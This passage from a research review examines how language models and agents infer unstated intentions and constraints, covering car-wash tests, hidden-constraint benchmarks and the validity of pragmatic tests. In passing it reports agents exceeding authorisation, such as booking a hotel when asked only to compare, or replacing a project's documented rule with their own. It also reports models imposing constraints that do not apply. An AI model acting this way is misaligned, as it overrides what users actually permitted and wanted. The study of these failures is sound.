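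Formal wording also lowered the agents' performance, although it was not meant to hide the request. Chen and colleagues suggest that both styles make the request less explicit by moving its main verb, such as "delete" in "Delete Priya's last email". Only 5% of the indirect WorkBench rewrites and 16% of the formal ones kept the original main verb in its place. But only 14% of the verbose rewrites kept it there, and they lowered performance by just 1.9 points, so the verb's position can't be the whole explanation.

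The instructions for the formal rewrites suggest another. They recommend openings such as "Could you please confirm..." and "I wanted to check...", which suit a question about an email but not an order to delete one. "Could you please confirm the deletion of Priya's email?" may sound like a question about something that has already happened, and an agent might reasonably answer it without using a tool. Every formal WorkBench rewrite passed the check on intent. However, the version of that check printed in the paper tests whether two questions request the same information, which is a poor way to tell whether two instructions require the same action.

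The study therefore gives good evidence that wording affects whether agents finish a task, but weaker evidence that they fail because they can't interpret hints. A fairer test would use indirect requests written by people and check that other people can carry them out.

### Recognising an intention and responding to it

Even an agent that understands a hint may not act on it. In *Is the Pope Catholic? Yes, the Pope is Catholic*, Yerukola, Vaduguru and colleagues (2024) compared models' ability to choose what a speaker meant with their ability to write the listener's reply. The stories they used came from Hu and colleagues and involved indirect speech, irony, flouted maxims and metaphor.

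GPT-4 scored each reply by comparing it with two reference replies, one to the intended meaning and one to the literal meaning. For example, Kelly jokes that she has a list of a million books to read over the summer. "That sounds like a great plan" counts as a reply to what she meant, and "That's quite an ambitious reading list" as a reply to what she said.

The five models, all versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Zephyr, replied to the intended meaning only 50–55% of the time on average, when guessing would give 50%. They did best on indirect speech and worst on flouted maxims, where they often chose the right meaning from the options but didn't reply to it. This gap varied across models and types of language.

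Mistral reached 60% when it first wrote down what it thought the speaker meant, and 75% when the researchers told it the correct meaning and the type of non-literal language. Much of its difficulty was therefore in working out the meaning, but a quarter of its replies still failed even when it was given the meaning. Some of these failures may be scoring errors. Calling Kelly's list ambitious could be playing along with her joke, and individual human judges agreed with GPT-4's verdicts only 77% of the time.

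These models are now old, but Sieker and Zarrieß found a similar gap in GPT-4o, with false presuppositions rather than indirect requests. On one set of political questions, GPT-4o had failed to reject the false claim in 39% of the cases that it later judged correctly.

Hota and Jokinen (2025), in *Implicature in Interaction*, tested whether telling a model what kind of response a user wants improves its replies. They wrote 30 prompts, each implying that the user wanted information, wanted guidance or was expressing a feeling. "My laptop is slow and keeps crashing", for instance, implies that the user wants guidance. People often disagreed about how to classify the prompts. GPT-4o chose the most common human answer for 26 of the 30, and GPT-3.5 for only 10.

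In a second experiment, 84 people rated replies from five models, including GPT-4o, as more relevant and higher in quality when the researchers had told the model which kind of prompt it was answering. The benefit didn't differ significantly between models, so there is no clear sign that the help mattered less for GPT-4o, even though it could usually classify the prompts itself. But the study didn't test an equally long instruction about something else, and any extra guidance might have improved the replies. In a third experiment, people who saw both versions also preferred the guided replies, but the researchers had picked those pairs from cases with large differences in the earlier ratings.

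The email agents need a similar test. Chen and colleagues compared direct and indirect requests but didn't ask the agents what the indirect ones meant. A researcher could ask an agent what the user wants before letting it use any tools, and in a separate run add the direct request after the hint. If the agent misinterprets the hint but completes the task when it also sees the direct request, it has trouble with inference. If it correctly explains that the user wants Priya's email deleted but still leaves it in the inbox, a better score on choosing interpretations won't help the user.

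## Do models respect constraints that users leave unstated?

Current models respect many constraints that users don't mention, but they still overlook some obvious ones and often apply constraints that don't hold. The email agents that Chen and colleagues tested had trouble with indirectly worded requests. Models can also mishandle a plainly worded request if it leaves out something that a good response must take into account.

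### Walking to the car wash

In February 2026, a social media user asked four chat assistants whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. All four told him to walk, overlooking that the car has to be there too. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a follow-up test of 53 models in which only five answered correctly across repeated trials.

Researchers often use a version with a slightly longer distance: "The car wash is 100 meters away. Should I walk or drive?" The explanations models give for answering "walk" don't suggest that they assume the car is already at the car wash. That assumption would make the answer sensible, and a listener might make it because a cooperative speaker who realises that the car needs to be there has no reason to ask. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, sorted the wrong answers that Claude Sonnet 4.5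 gave. About 70% considered only the distance, and about 20% added reasons such as saving fuel. The other 10% mentioned that the car had to be there but still recommended walking.

Li and colleagues tested whether seven open models would choose walking or driving for three errands: washing a car 100 metres away, filling its tank 50 metres away and replacing a flat tyre 80 metres away. They phrased each errand in six ways, giving 18 prompts per model. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B got 16 of its 18 prompts right, while the other six models got 9 of 108 right between them. The researchers compared the probabilities of "walk" and "drive" immediately after the prompt, so the models couldn't reason before answering and might do better in ordinary use.

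### The same trip for coffee

To find out how the distance affected the answers, Li and colleagues varied it from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. They did the same with a trip to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is near. Their score was:

score = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

A score above zero means the model prefers walking. If a model treated the car's presence as a requirement, its car-wash score would stay below zero at every distance, and the researchers expected the curve to be flat. In all seven models, however, the car-wash score fell with distance in nearly the same way as the coffee score, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.97, but was lower by 2.0 to 10.1 on average. The models therefore distinguished between the errands, but in six of them the short distance outweighed the difference, and they switched to "drive" only between 200 metres and 3 kilometres.

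This pattern makes the success of GPT-OSS-120B less impressive, because the model got the car wash right partly by only slightly favouring walking in the first place. Its score for coffee 10 metres away was 0.9, which means it gave "walk" only about 2.5 times the probability of "drive". The car wash lowered its scores by 2.5 on average, which would turn 0.9 into −1.6 and make "drive" about five times as probable as "walk". A hypothetical model with a coffee score of 6 would still say "walk" after the same reduction.

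A flat curve is a strict standard, though, because a model could prefer driving at every distance, and so always answer correctly, while being more confident at 100 kilometres, as GPT-OSS-120B was. A broader test by the same team provides stronger evidence against this model. On 142 prompts that each contain a hidden constraint, GPT-OSS-120B had the lowest accuracy of 14 models, at 70.6%.

### Removing the constraint

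A model can correctly answer "drive" either because it has recognized that the car must be at the car wash or because it treats driving as the safe choice. Asking about a trip to the car wash to buy a gift card, when walking is fine, can distinguish these two reasons.

Li and colleagues built a test on this principle called CORE-100, with 100 pairs of everyday scenarios that differ by a small edit, such as changing a couch to a lamp, which one person can carry. Each edit had to reverse the action that human raters preferred, with at least four of five agreeing on each version. Ten models chose between two actions, seven times per scenario. The table shows how often six of the models chose the action that respects the constraint, first when the constraint applied and then when it didn't. The last column is the difference, the same kind of sensitivity measure as in the stories about the broken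 heater.

| | Constraint applies | Constraint absent | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 88 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 17% | 83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 82 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87% | 24% | 64 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 41 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 87 |

Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a constraint that applied, so a benchmark that tested only such cases would have ranked it first. It ranks fourth of the ten models when the paired scenarios without the constraint are also counted. All ten models applied absent constraints more often than they missed real ones. The human scores are somewhat inflated because the researchers used the same ratings to select the scenarios. The forced-choice format also ruled out conditional answers such as "Walk, unless you're taking the car", which a chat assistant could give.

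Most of the missed constraints were of the car-wash type, in which something has to be at the destination. In these scenarios, the ten models chose correctly 73% of the time on average when the constraint applied, compared with at least 92% for every other type. GPT-5.4 chose correctly only 47% of the time. When the errand was to have new tyres put on a car across the street, the models correctly said "drive" 46% of the time on average. The model versions were from July 2026, months after the original question had spread online, so memorising that question evidently hadn't solved the problem.

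### Making the model state the task first

Jo ran 20 trials with each of six system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives a model) to see what would make Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer the car wash question correctly. One prompt used STAR, a job interview format in which the model describes the situation, task, action and result in that order.

| System prompt | Correct |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
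| An expert role | 0% |
| Role and facts about the user, including where the car is parked | 30% |
| Role and STAR | 85% |
| Role, STAR and facts about the user | 95% |
| All of these and further background | 100% |

Telling the model that the car was in the driveway helped much less than making it state the task. When the prompt included only the role and STAR, all 17 correct answers described the task as getting the *car* to the car wash, while the three wrong ones described it as getting the person there. Once the model has written that the car must get there, that text influences the rest of its answer, as thinking does.

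The benefit can disappear in a longer prompt. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, Jo (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the same STAR instructions, and it answered correctly in all 100 trials. When Jo placed the instructions inside the system prompt of a real interview-coaching product, which was more than 60 lines long, the model answered correctly in 0% of trials with one user profile and 30% with another. That prompt also told the model to lead with specifics. In one case, the model began with "Short answer: Walk." and then went through the four steps, correctly noting that the car had to be there, but too late to change the recommendation.

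Both of Jo's studies used a single question to which the right answer was always "drive", so a prompt that simply made "drive" more likely would have looked just as good. Li and colleagues ran a stricter check, testing four models on their 100 pairs with three prompts. The prompts asked for step-by-step thinking, a list of the conditions the goal requires, or a breakdown of the goal into steps. Only one of the twelve combinations of model and prompt produced a significant improvement, of about 4 points. Some of the models had little room to improve when the constraint applied, so STAR might still help a model that misses constraints as often as Sonnet 4.5 did. However, there was room to reduce the opposite error, applying a constraint that was absent, and the prompts mostly failed to do so. A fourth prompt, which asked the model to imagine that the most salient thing in the scenario was missing,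 made DeepSeek R1 apply absent constraints 31 points more often.

### Tasks that cannot work

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) presents a harder set of questions on which newer models have failed. It examines how prominent details, especially numbers, can distract a model from checking whether a plan could work at all. Each of its 1,145 requests assumes something impossible, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, refuelling a battery-electric car at a petrol station or paying with a photograph of banknotes, and includes figures that could prompt a calculation. The model passes only if it points out the problem and doesn't supply a plan that ignores it.

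Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the 12 models, at 54.8%, followed by GPT-5.5 at 45.5%. Eight models scored below 30%. These rates are a poor guide to how models handle ordinary requests, because Wu and colleagues rewrote the questions until a strong model failed them and kept those versions. They state that they designed the test to expose weaknesses, not to estimate how common they are. Every request in the test is also impossible, so a model that objected to everything would get a perfect score.

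GLM-5.1 noticed the problem but carried on anyway in 44.0% of its answers, and refused to go along in only 27.1%. As with false presuppositions, noticing a problem didn't ensure that the model acted on it. Wu and colleagues also found that models could often state the relevant fact without the distracting task. They ran this check on answers in which the model had already noticed the problem, so it doesn't show how often the other failures came from missing knowledge.

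### What users leave out when they give orders

*Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026), by researchers at the data company Labelbox, tested whether agents look for information that the user didn't mention. It used 205 scenarios set on an iPhone, which Claude Opus 4.5 simulated by following a detailed script. The agent received a request and a list of available actions, and could not ask the user anything.

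In one scenario, the user wants to connect a colleague's AirPods so that each of them can listen to a podcast through one earbud. The agent passes if it meets four conditions:

1. It pairs and connects the colleague's AirPods.
2. It turns on mono audio, so that each earbud plays both stereo channels.
3. It centres the sound balance, which the phone has set heavily towards the right.
4. It leaves the podcast playing, although turning on mono audio pauses it.

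The request mentions only the first and implies the last. The agent can find out about the other two by checking the audio settings.

Other scenarios involve privacy, accessibility or actions that can't be undone. For example, someone who asks an agent to forward an email thread to a new supplier presumably doesn't want the supplier to see internal comments about pricing.

GPT-5.2-pro did best of the 16 models, meeting every condition in 48.3% of scenarios. GPT-5 did so in 44.9%, Claude Opus 4.5 in 39.5% and Gemini 3 Pro in 38.5%. In an average scenario, GPT-5.2-pro still met 72.7% of the conditions. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter examined 156 partly successful runs and found that agents often acted without first exploring their environment. Agents also turned on a feature but missed the settings it depended on, or changed a setting without checking whether the change should be temporary.

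### Why 48.3% is not an everyday failure rate

A language model helped write the scenarios and revised them when another model solved them. The researchers then kept a scenario only if at least one leading model failed it and at least one passed it. This filter removes impossible scenarios, but it also removes any that every leading model passes.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the filter alone can matter. Suppose five models each independently fail 5% of all scenarios.

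chance that at least one fails = 1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.23

failure rate of each model on the scenarios kept ≈ 0.05 / 0.23 ≈ 22%

A model that fails one request in twenty would thus fail more than one in five on the benchmark. Real models tend to fail on the same scenarios, which would change the figure, and the earlier revisions also make the scenarios harder. The benchmark can therefore show which kinds of omission cause models to fail, but its results don't imply that half of all requests to GPT-5.2-pro on a phone will go wrong.

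### Paying twice

Sometimes the user doesn't know what the task requires. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, illustrate this with an online shop whose checkout keeps timing out. The owner tells an agent, "Add a retry module to pay again." The instruction sounds reasonable, but following it literally leads to trouble:

1. A customer pays, and the shop sends the payment request.
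2. The payment provider charges the customer.
3. The provider's response gets lost on the way back.
4. The shop sees no response and records a timeout.
5. The new module sends the payment request again.
6. The provider charges the customer a second time.

The shop's owner wants each order charged exactly once, and would say so if asked, but doesn't know that retrying a timed-out payment can charge an order twice. The logs show that timed-out payments have usually gone through. An agent that reads them can find out whether an order has been paid for before trying again.

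TiGanEval, a benchmark by Liu and colleagues, has 64 tasks like this, 40 in software engineering and 24 in research. Each task has five requirements that the agent can discover from files, records or experiments, and the agent succeeds only if its work meets all five. The agent gets either a full instruction, which states everything, or a partial one, which covers at most two requirements and in 39% of tasks none. With the partial instruction, it has up to four attempts, and after each failed attempt a simulated user describes what went wrong, for example that a customer was charged twice.

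| | Full instruction | Partial, first attempt | Partial, within four attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-v2.6-Pro | 81.3% | 28.1% | 62.5% |
| Kimi-K3 | 75.0% | 21.9% | 59.4% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 64.1% | 10.9% | 29.7% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 78.1% | 10.9% | 31.3% |

On the first attempt, the eight strongest models lost between 53 and 67 percentage points. Some loss is unavoidable when the instruction omits at least three of five requirements, and the comparison doesn't include a score for skilled people given the same partial instructions. Human reviewers checked that the evidence for each requirement was available, but such evidence is easier to recognize when you already know the requirement.

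The agents often looked for the relevant information and still failed. In 21 of 100 failed runs that the researchers examined, the agent ran a test that showed the violation but never fixed it. In another 25, the agent replaced a documented project rule with its own.

Real users also leave requirements unstated. Liu and colleagues judged that 56% of 100 coding sessions from SWE-chat, a collection of conversations between users and coding agents, began with an incomplete instruction. In those sessions, about 52% of the useful requirements that users added later could have been inferred before the user stated them. An agent might not have been able to infer them all at the start, because the annotators counted evidence that appeared during the session, such as errors. The annotators also knew which requirement to look for.

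### Meant, endorsed or unknown

Unstated constraints differ in how they relate to the speaker's mind, which determines how an agent can find out about them.

| Relation to the speaker | Example | Can pragmatic inference supply it? | Would asking help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The speaker meant it | "Delete old documents" doesn't include files for current projects | Yes | Yes |
| The speaker would endorse it if asked | The car has to be at the car wash | Only partly | Yes, if the agent knows what to ask about |
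| The speaker doesn't know of it | A retry must skip orders that customers have already paid for | No | Only after the agent has found the evidence |

Listeners can fully recover the first kind of constraint through pragmatic inference, because the speaker intends them to work it out. For example, a person who asks someone to get rid of old documents expects them to understand that "old" means "no longer needed".

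For the second kind, the listener uses pragmatic inference to identify the speaker's goal, and knowledge of the world to work out what that goal requires. Anyone who sincerely asks whether to walk to the car wash hasn't considered that the car needs to be there, so they can't have meant to convey it. But the listener can still infer it from the speaker's wish for a clean car. The coat on the heater is another constraint of this kind.

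The third kind requires investigation, because an agent can't discover that the provider's responses get lost just by reasoning about what the shop owner means by "pay again". The agent still needs pragmatic inference, since it must understand that the owner wants completed orders and not just repeated payment requests before it can recognise the logs as a warning.

The same constraint can belong in different rows depending on the speaker. An experienced payments engineer who asks for a retry module probably means one that can't charge twice. This makes it hard to treat a benchmark score as a measure of pragmatic inference. TiGanEval deliberately tests constraints that the user doesn't know of, while Sirdeshmukh and Wetter's scenarios mix the first two kinds. An agent that understands speakers perfectly could still fail either test because it didn't open the right file.

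### Adding requirements that nobody wanted

An agent that looks for hidden requirements will sometimes find ones that don't exist. The AirPods scenario shows how easily this can happen. The phone's sound balance is an accessibility setting, and a user with unequal hearing may have moved it to the right on purpose. Centring it makes sense while two people share the earbuds, but the user will want the old setting back afterwards. The published conditions require the agent to centre the balance, but not to restore the old setting or mention the change.

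Agents can also go beyond what a user authorised, even when they correctly infer what the user wants. *HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that books a hotel when it was asked only to compare hotels. The user probably did want to book one eventually, but hadn't yet given the agent permission to do so.

Software that grades agents can also apply a hidden constraint where it doesn't hold. Li and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to grade answers to their paired scenarios. When its instructions named the hidden constraint, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong in scenarios where the constraint no longer applied. When it had only the question and the right answer, it graded all 480 responses correctly. Training a model on grades from the first setup would reward it for inferring constraints that don't apply.

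The tests by Wu and colleagues and by Sirdeshmukh and Wetter can't detect over-inference, because every task contains something the model should infer. The tests made up entirely of hints have the same limitation.

### When to ask

An agent that isn't sure what the user wants can ask. A simple way to decide is to compare the expected benefit of a question with the cost of interrupting the user:

ask if q × p × L > c

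Here p is the probability that the agent's best guess is wrong, L is the loss if it acts on a wrong guess, q is the probability that the user's answer would prevent the mistake, and c is the loss from asking.

Suppose, using invented figures, that an agent is about to delete old documents, and there is a 5% chance that one of them is still needed and would take ten hours to recreate. If the user would spot the file nine times out of ten when asked, asking saves an average of 0.9 × 0.05 × 600 = 27 minutes, which easily justifies a one-minute interruption. If the agent can move the files to a recoverable folder instead, the loss L becomes small and the question may not be worth asking. An assistant also shouldn't ask whether the user wants the car at the car wash, because the chance p of getting this wrong is close to zero.

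Asking the user works poorly when they don't know about the constraint. TiGanEval lets agents question a simulated user, who can share only what they know. If an agent asks the shop owner "Should I retry failed payments?", the owner will say yes, and q is practically zero. If it reads the logs first, it can ask "Most of these customers have already been charged. Should I leave them out?", which the owner can easily answer. Liu and colleagues contrast their tasks with earlier benchmarks such as Ambig-SWE and HiL-Bench, in which the user knows the missing information and the agent needs to ask for it. An agent that did well on those benchmarks could still fail on TiGanEval, and one that always investigated without asking would do badly on HiL-Bench because the project doesn't contain the answers.

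### How literal developers want their models to be

Developers have published general norms for these cases. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude asks the model to interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally. It also asks Claude to respect standards that users might not mention even if asked to list their goals, such as staying with the programming language they are already using. This covers much of the second kind of constraint. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec likewise tells models to consider the intention behind an instruction as well as its wording. It also tells them to weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the burden on the user when deciding whether to ask a clarifying question, much as the formula above does.

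Neither norm specifies how far an agent should go in looking for constraints that the user doesn't know of, and a model's behaviour depends on its system prompt as well as its developer's general aims. Liu and colleagues compared a system prompt that told agents to treat the instruction as complete with one that told them to treat it as evidence of what the project needed. With the second prompt, the share of requirements met on the first attempt was 16 to 34 percentage points higher for the eight strongest models. GPT-5.6-Sol went from 31.9% to 48.8%, still far below the 88.8% it reached when the instruction stated every requirement.

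## Do pragmatic test scores predict how a model reads real instructions?

A company choosing a model for its email assistant might look at scores on tests of hints and indirect replies, hoping that a high-scoring model will also infer what employees leave out of their instructions. Nobody seems to have published a study comparing many models' pragmatic scores with how well they handle unstated constraints. In the nearest study, scores on commonsense tests predicted scores on pragmatic ones for some tasks but not for others.

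### What a valid score would have to show

A *construct* is a quality that researchers want to measure but can't observe directly, such as openness to experience in a person or pragmatic ability in a language model. *Construct validity* is the degree to which evidence supports treating a score as a measure of that quality. In *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review of psychological research on language models, Lin (2027) points out that validity applies to an interpretation of a score, not to the test itself. A model's score on a four-option irony test may be good evidence that it can recognise an ironic meaning but poor evidence that it will reply sensibly to an ironic user.

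*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) describes two patterns that support such an interpretation. Tests of the same construct should rank models similarly (*convergent validity*), and their scores should correlate more strongly with each other than with scores on tests of something else (*discriminant validity*). If irony scores correlated with geography scores as strongly as with scores on hints, researchers would have little reason to treat pragmatic ability as separate. Pragmatic ability may not even be a single ability, since *Are BabyLMs Deaf to Gricean Maxims?* (2025), a study of models trained on small amounts of text, found that correlations among pragmatic skills weakened as the models got more training data.

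*Criterion validity* is the degree to which a test score tracks the performance outside the test that it should indicate. *Predictive validity* is the case where somebody uses the score to forecast that performance, as a company does when it picks a model before deploying it. Here the outside performance, or *criterion*, could be the share of tasks in which an agent respects the constraints that users leave unstated. Good evidence that pragmatic scores predict it would have four parts:

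- Models with higher pragmatic scores respect more unstated constraints.
- The difference remains among models that do equally well when the instruction states everything.
- Pragmatic scores improve on the forecast that a general test, such as an academic exam, would give. Researchers call this *incremental validity*.
- The forecast also works for families of models that the researchers did not use to work it out.

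A company that only wants a forecast could do without the third part. But then it might as well use the general test.

### Commonsense tests as predictors

In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Gevers and Daelemans (2026) ran this kind of analysis with commonsense tests as the predictors. They tested 23 open models from the Llama 3, Gemma 2, Pythia, OPT, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral families, with between 1 and 72 billion parameters. They used four multiple-choice tests: WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to), HellaSwag (picking a plausible continuation), Social IQA and Physical IQA. They also used a revised version of each test, with some questions removed or reworded.

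The criteria were eight tasks that require a model to use information the text doesn't state. Three of them test pragmatics directly, through presupposition, implicature and indirect requests. The presupposition and implicature items come from the template sentences of Jeretič and colleagues, and the indirect requests are the EPITOME stories, such as the one about the broken heater. Gevers and Daelemans scored everything by log-likelihood.

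The table shows which tasks had statistically significant correlations with the commonsense tests, and how well commonsense scores helped predict results for a family left out of the calculation. R² is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average, and negative for worse predictions. Macro-F1 is an alternative to accuracy that gives each possible answer equal weight, so a model gains little by always choosing the most common one.

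| Task | Items (approx.) | Simple correlations | R² for an unseen family |
|---|---|---|---|
| False beliefs | 192 | Positive | 0.48 (accuracy), 0.27 (macro-F1) |
| TRIP (physical changes in a story) | 100 | Positive | 0.45, 0.40 |
| Presupposition | 201 | None positive | 0.24, 0.08 |
| Implicature | 121 | Several negative, on macro-F1 | Above 0 on macro-F1 only |
| Indirect requests | 64 | None positive, some negative | Above 0 on macro-F1 only |
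| TimeDial (time expressions in dialogue) | 60 | None positive | Above 0 on accuracy only |
| Sarc7 (types of sarcasm) | 100 | Positive, mainly on accuracy | Below 0 |
| CEI (a speaker's feelings) | 31 | None positive | Below 0 |

Commonsense scores therefore predicted false beliefs and physical changes fairly well, presuppositions a little, and the other pragmatic tasks poorly or inconsistently. The R² figures somewhat overstate how well the scores predict, because they come from the best of three combinations of original and revised tests. Revising the tests didn't improve prediction. WinoGrande correlated at 0.88 with false beliefs, and its reworded version at only 0.35.

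These correlations could arise simply because some models are better at everything. To check, Gevers and Daelemans calculated *partial correlations*:

1. They replaced every score with the model's rank.
2. They used a model's size, its family and its results on three control tests (grammar, academic subjects and graduate-level science) to predict its rank on a commonsense test and on a task.
3. They subtracted the predictions from the actual ranks, which left only what size, family and general ability could not explain.
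4. They correlated what was left.

No partial correlation remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Commonsense scores may still carry extra information, since 23 models in six families give little statistical power after so many controls. The predictions for unseen families suggest that they do for a few tasks. For accuracy on false beliefs, model size and the control tests alone gave an R² of about −0.28, and adding commonsense scores raised it to 0.48.

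Matching a test to a task by subject didn't help either. Overall, matched pairs, such as Social IQA and a task about feelings and beliefs, correlated less strongly than mismatched pairs, such as Physical IQA and the same task. Anyone who used these tests to choose a model would often choose badly, because a model's rank moved by about six places out of 23 between a commonsense test and a task. On average, about one model was in the top three on both a test and a task.

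The negative results for implicature may come from how developers trained the models. All the Pythia and OPT models are base models, and all the others had instruction tuning. Kou and colleagues found that models often read "some" more literally after later stages of training. If "not all" is scored as the correct reading, older base models could beat newer models that do much better on commonsense tests. Gevers and Daelemans also corrected the implicature and presupposition scores with the neutral prompt "N/A", and *Batch Calibration* showed that this kind of correction can make results worse on pairs of sentences.

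For a company choosing an assistant, the study's main limit is that it predicts pragmatic scores rather than using them to predict other behavior. An analysis that used scores on understanding hints to predict actions such as deleting emails might give different results. The outcomes the study predicts are also scored on short test items, and its models date from 2022 to 2024 and had no chance to reason before answering.

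### How a study could miss a real relationship

Even if pragmatic ability strongly affects how models handle instructions, a study could easily find a weak correlation. One reason is that test scores are partly luck. The *reliability* of a test is the share of the variation in its scores that comes from lasting differences between models. Low reliability shrinks a correlation, an effect called *attenuation*:

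observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one test × reliability of the other)

With a true correlation of 0.8 and reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.7, this gives:

0.8 × √(0.5 × 0.7) ≈ 0.47

A reliability of 0.5 is plausible for a short test. Suppose models would get 75% of all possible questions right on average, with a standard deviation of 10 points between models, and the questions are equally hard. On a 20-question test, luck would add a standard deviation of about 9 points, so the reliability would be about 0.53. With 200 questions, it would be about 0.92. The sitcom test by Cao and colleagues has 20 questions per phenomenon.

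Adding more questions to a test doesn't remove the noise caused by prompt wording. Lin cites studies in which trivial changes to a prompt, such as extra spaces, changed accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. In another study Lin cites, models changed their moral judgements when the researchers replaced "Respond with one word only" with "Can you respond with one word only?" A pragmatic score from a single prompt may partly measure how well that prompt suits each model.

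The number of models matters too. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter tested 16, which is a lot for a benchmark of agents but few for a correlation. The usual way to get a 95% confidence interval is to convert the correlation r to another scale, add and subtract the margin of error for n models, and convert back:

z = ½ × ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)), with a margin of 1.96 / √(n − 3)

For r = 0.5 and 16 models, z is 0.55 and the margin is 0.54, so the interval for the correlation runs from about 0.01 to 0.80. The data would be consistent with either a negligible relationship or a very strong one. With 100 models, the interval would be 0.34 to 0.63. These calculations treat the models as independent, but models from the same developer often share data and training methods, so 16 models from four families provide less information than 16 unrelated ones.

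Attenuation makes a real correlation harder to detect in a small sample. If the true correlation is 0.8 and unreliable tests reduce it to 0.47, the confidence interval for 16 models is −0.03 to 0.78. Because this interval includes zero, a careless reader might conclude that pragmatic scores predict nothing.

A correlation also needs scores that differ. Of the eight models evaluated on READI, the test of hints with pictures, five got 14 of the 15 standard English requests right. That score doesn't distinguish the five, although their results on mild hints ranged from 40% to 87%. The tasks being predicted can also be too hard to separate models. *EnactToM* (2026) tests whether agents act on what others know and believe. The seven leading models it tested all scored zero on the hard tasks when success was required on all three runs, so no other test could predict differences among them on that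 measure.

### Better at everything

A strong correlation between pragmatic test scores and how well a model reads real instructions may reflect general ability rather than pragmatic ability, because scores on very different tests tend to rise together. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on 10 benchmarks and found that a single underlying factor accounted for 75% of the variation in their scores. The figure was almost 70% in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) and 90% in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), which used only five benchmarks and 19 models.

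*MultiPragEval* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tests models with questions about Grice's maxims in four languages. In one, Emily asks Charlie why he has so many oranges, and he replies, "My uncle lives in Florida." The model should infer that the uncle sent them. The researchers compared 11 models' scores on the English questions with published results from other evaluations, including Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two models' responses. Of the measures in the study, those votes come closest to performance in ordinary use.

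The pragmatic scores had a Kendall correlation of 0.84 with the Arena ratings, which looks like strong criterion validity. But they also correlated at 0.95 with MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, and at 0.92 with MATH, a set of mathematics problems. From the published scores, one can calculate that MMLU itself correlates at about 0.85 with the Arena ratings. The partial correlation between pragmatic scores and Arena ratings, with MMLU held constant, is therefore:

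(0.84 − 0.95 × 0.85) / √((1 − 0.95²) × (1 − 0.85²)) ≈ 0.2

The pragmatic test added little information about these models' Arena ratings beyond what their MMLU scores already provided. This estimate is very rough because it covers only 11 models, and Arena voters reward many things besides respect for unstated constraints. The models also ranged from Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters to GPT-4, and GPT-4 would score higher on almost any test.

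Newer methods try to separate specific skills from this general factor. The usual *latent factor model* explains each test score as a weighted sum of a few hidden abilities plus error. Kearns argues that the main ability it extracts from language models' scores is often little more than a stand-in for their size. *Observational scaling laws*, which computer scientists use to predict scores on new tests, take size into account but ignore measurement error. His *structured capabilities model* combines the two:

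size → abilities → test scores, with error

Model size can influence every ability, and each ability influences scores on several tests, but abilities can also differ between models in ways that size doesn't explain. When applied to results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, this approach removed the dominant factor and predicted scores on tests outside the original set more accurately than observational scaling laws did.

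A researcher could use the same approach to test whether indirect replies, hints and irony still draw on a shared ability after controlling for model size, and whether that ability predicts how agents handle instructions. The analysis would also need to control for data and training, since OLMo-2 did better than GPT-3 on indirect replies with less than a fifth as many parameters. Developers of closed models often don't publish their models' size, data or training details.

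Controlling for general ability can also remove part of the effect under study, if understanding what people want is one of the things that make a model good in general. The partial correlation then shows only whether pragmatic tests add anything to the tests that developers already run. They could, since general ratings don't capture everything. Li and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 and a large Qwen3 model had nearly the same Arena rating but differed by 24.2 points on AwarenessBench, although pragmatic reasoning is only one of the 15 parts of that composite score.

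### Why the skill might carry over

Inferring some unstated constraints takes the same reasoning as understanding an indirect reply, since both require guessing what the speaker is trying to do. A model that is bad at this should do badly at both.

Models that do better on one test also tend to do better on related ones. *On Emergent Social World Models* found this for theory of mind and pragmatics, and Koo and colleagues found it for indirect speech acts and implicature in Korean. But these are correlations between sets of test questions, so they may partly reflect the shared format.

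Training experiments are better evidence of a shared skill, because they change one model instead of comparing many. *PragReST* (2026) trained Qwen3 models to reason about implied meaning and raised their scores on all four of its pragmatic benchmarks. The 14-billion-parameter model gained an average of 5.5% on the three benchmarks that use accuracy, and its score on the fourth, AltPrag, rose from 7.78 to 8.14. A comparison model, whose training data included an expanded version of the LUDWIG questions, improved on LUDWIG but not on the other benchmarks. Pragmatic training can therefore teach a general skill or only prepare a model for one test. Only a general skill could be expected to help with real instructions, and *PragReST* didn't test whether it does.

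In a test closer to real instructions, *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026) had models build something from instructions that sometimes left out a detail, without telling them how to handle the gaps. With a speaker who relied on context, GPT filled the gaps as intended in 98% of cases, Claude in 92.4% and Gemini in 88.8%. So these models do act on what a speaker leaves unsaid, at least in a small task where the missing detail is the only difficulty. They still tended to choose the contextually plausible reading with a second speaker, for whom it was often wrong.

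### Why it might not

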